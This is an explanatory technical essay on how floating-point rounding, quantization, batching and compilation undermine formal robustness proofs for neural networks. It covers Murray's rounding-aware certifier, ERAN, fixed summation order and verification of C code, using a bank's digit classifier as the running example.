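Verifiers usually read a network from a file in ONNX, a standard format for moving models between programs. An ONNX file lists the weights and operations but does not specify the order of the arithmetic. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* notes that ONNX also lacks a formal definition of its operations. In 2024, the ONNX documentation described convolution in one sentence, without a formula. A working group is developing a stricter version of the format for safety-related systems.

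The software that answers requests may differ from this file. Even a correct compiler can change how numbers are rounded. In 2025, researchers also showed that compilation can change a model's behaviour on chosen inputs.

Reduced precision changes the weights themselves. Suppose a company stores each weight to two decimal places to save memory. A weight of 0.3137 becomes 0.31, and the running network is *f*(*w*′, *x*) instead of *f*(*w*, *x*). A proof about *w* does not cover *w*′, however similar the two networks' test scores are. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* cites two studies that found that verifiers designed for floating-point networks do not necessarily work for networks converted to low-precision numbers.

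Results can vary even when the file and the software stay the same. Servers often process requests in batches, and the batch size can affect which kernel a library chooses. The scores for a cheque can therefore depend slightly on how many other cheques arrived at the same time. *TAO* (2025) also lists GPU scheduling as a cause, because it can change the order in which the hardware combines partial sums.

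Such differences don't change the result when one digit scores well above the other nine. They can matter more in a language model, because it chooses one token at a time. If two tokens have almost equal scores, rounding can reverse their order, and the model then continues from a different token. This is one way batch size and hardware can affect accuracy, as in the reasoning model whose accuracy varied by up to 9%.

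### Leaving room for rounding

One remedy is to calculate how far rounding can move the scores and to require a lead larger than that. Murray built a certifier that does this. Call the score of the chosen digit minus the highest other score the margin. The running network gives a margin *m* for the picture *x*₀, and the certifier has to show that the margin stays positive for every picture within *ε*:

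*m* − *E*₁ − *Kε* − *E*₂ > 0

The exact margin at *x*₀ may be lower than *m* by up to *E*₁, the largest possible rounding error there. Moving to a nearby picture can lower the exact margin by up to *Kε*, where *K* limits how fast it can change. Running the network on that picture can lower the result by a further *E*₂. (The full check repeats this for each of the other nine digits.)

Suppose *m* is 0.50, *Kε* is 0.45 and each rounding error is at most 0.01. Then 0.03 remains and the guarantee holds. With coarser arithmetic and errors of up to 0.04, the remainder would be −0.03, and the certifier could not certify the result.

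The table shows what this costs in 32-bit arithmetic, as the share of test pictures that Murray could certify:

| Pictures | Ignoring rounding | Allowing for rounding | With extra measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
| Fashion MNIST | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
| CIFAR10 | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |

The extra measurements come from running the same network in 64 bits, which gives a tighter estimate of the 32-bit errors. The effect is worst on CIFAR10 because the rounding bound grows with the size of the whole input, while the change to be certified is very small by comparison. The certifier takes only milliseconds per picture and rejected all the false guarantees from the earlier searches, but it could not certify any pictures in 16-bit arithmetic.

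An older verifier that allows for rounding, ERAN, loses more. On Fashion MNIST, its share of pictures both correct and proved stable would be 49.43% in exact arithmetic, but its 32-bit version reached 0.02%. (ERAN covers a different kind of change, so its percentages are not directly comparable with Murray's.)

Murray proved the theory in Rocq, but the certifier is about 2,000 lines of unverified Python. The error bound holds for any order of summation, one of the main differences between computers, but it does not cover every shortcut in real software. For example, TensorFlow's 32-bit code replaces extremely small numbers with zero, so Murray ran the networks in NumPy, a Python library for numerical computation. An extension of the theory covers that shortcut, but Murray has not checked the extension by machine. Murray leaves fused operations and hardware-specific kernels to future work.

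It would take less work to verify a slightly larger change than necessary, say 0.1, and claim the result only for 0.09999. Jia and Rinard warn that this guarantees nothing, because nobody has shown that the difference is large enough to cover the rounding error. The method would easily fail on the function *f* above.

### Fixing the arithmetic

If the software always adds numbers in the same order, the running model at least computes a single, well-defined function. Gensyn fixed the order for training, and similar methods work for inference. According to *TAO*, such systems run considerably slower and take considerable engineering effort. Fixing the order also does not by itself make an existing proof apply to the software. The verifier must either model that order or bound the error for every possible order, and Zombori and colleagues note that parallel hardware can add the same numbers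 in exponentially many ways.

Adding whole numbers avoids the problem, because the sum is the same in any order as long as the total fits in the format. Jia and Rinard therefore suggest networks whose weights and intermediate results take only a limited set of evenly spaced values. For binarized networks, the most extreme kind, existing verifiers can be complete and free of rounding errors. But researchers know less about how to train such networks to resist small changes to their inputs.

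### Verifying the code that runs

Another approach is to verify the program instead of an idealised network. Manino and colleagues wrote neural networks and their parts as C code, which specifies the number format and the order of every operation. They gave eight general-purpose software verifiers 912 tasks, with 15 minutes for each. On average, the tools answered 11% of the tasks correctly and 3% incorrectly, and reached no verdict on the rest.

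Most of the wrong answers were false alarms, but one tool reported ten unsafe programs as safe. The tools solved 42% of the tasks on single layers, which were the easiest, and 3% and 0% of the tasks on two sets of networks taken from a verification competition. The largest network in the collection had about 170,000 weights, not many more than the digit classifier has.

The work also gives some evidence that rounding rarely changes the outcome in ordinary networks. The competition's verifiers had found counterexamples for 208 properties, and for 206 of them, at least one counterexample still worked when the team ran it on the C version.

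With verified code generation, a compiler proved correct could preserve the verified model's meaning, including its rounding, so there would be no need to search through the finished program. The compiler for ATL shows that such proofs are possible for a small language. Most existing equivalence proofs for GPU kernels assume exact arithmetic and would still need a bound on the rounding.

### Joining the two results

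For the bank, a complete argument about one picture of a 1 needs two statements. The first is about the weights:

exact margin(*w*, *x*) > *E*  for every picture *x* within *ε* of *x*₀

The second is about the code:

|running margin(*w*, *x*) − exact margin(*w*, *x*)| ≤ *E*  for the same pictures

Together, the two statements imply that the running margin is positive, so the software still classifies the input as a 1. The first statement could be true even if a kernel were faulty, and the second could be true even if the network's weights made it misclassify every 1.

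The two statements can be combined only if *E* describes the arithmetic the server uses and *w* is the same in both. A fingerprint of the model file can confirm that the server loaded the weights the verifier examined. The serving code must also scale the pixels as the proof assumes. If the bank later converts the file to 16 bits, both the weights and *E* change, and the bank has to prove both statements again.
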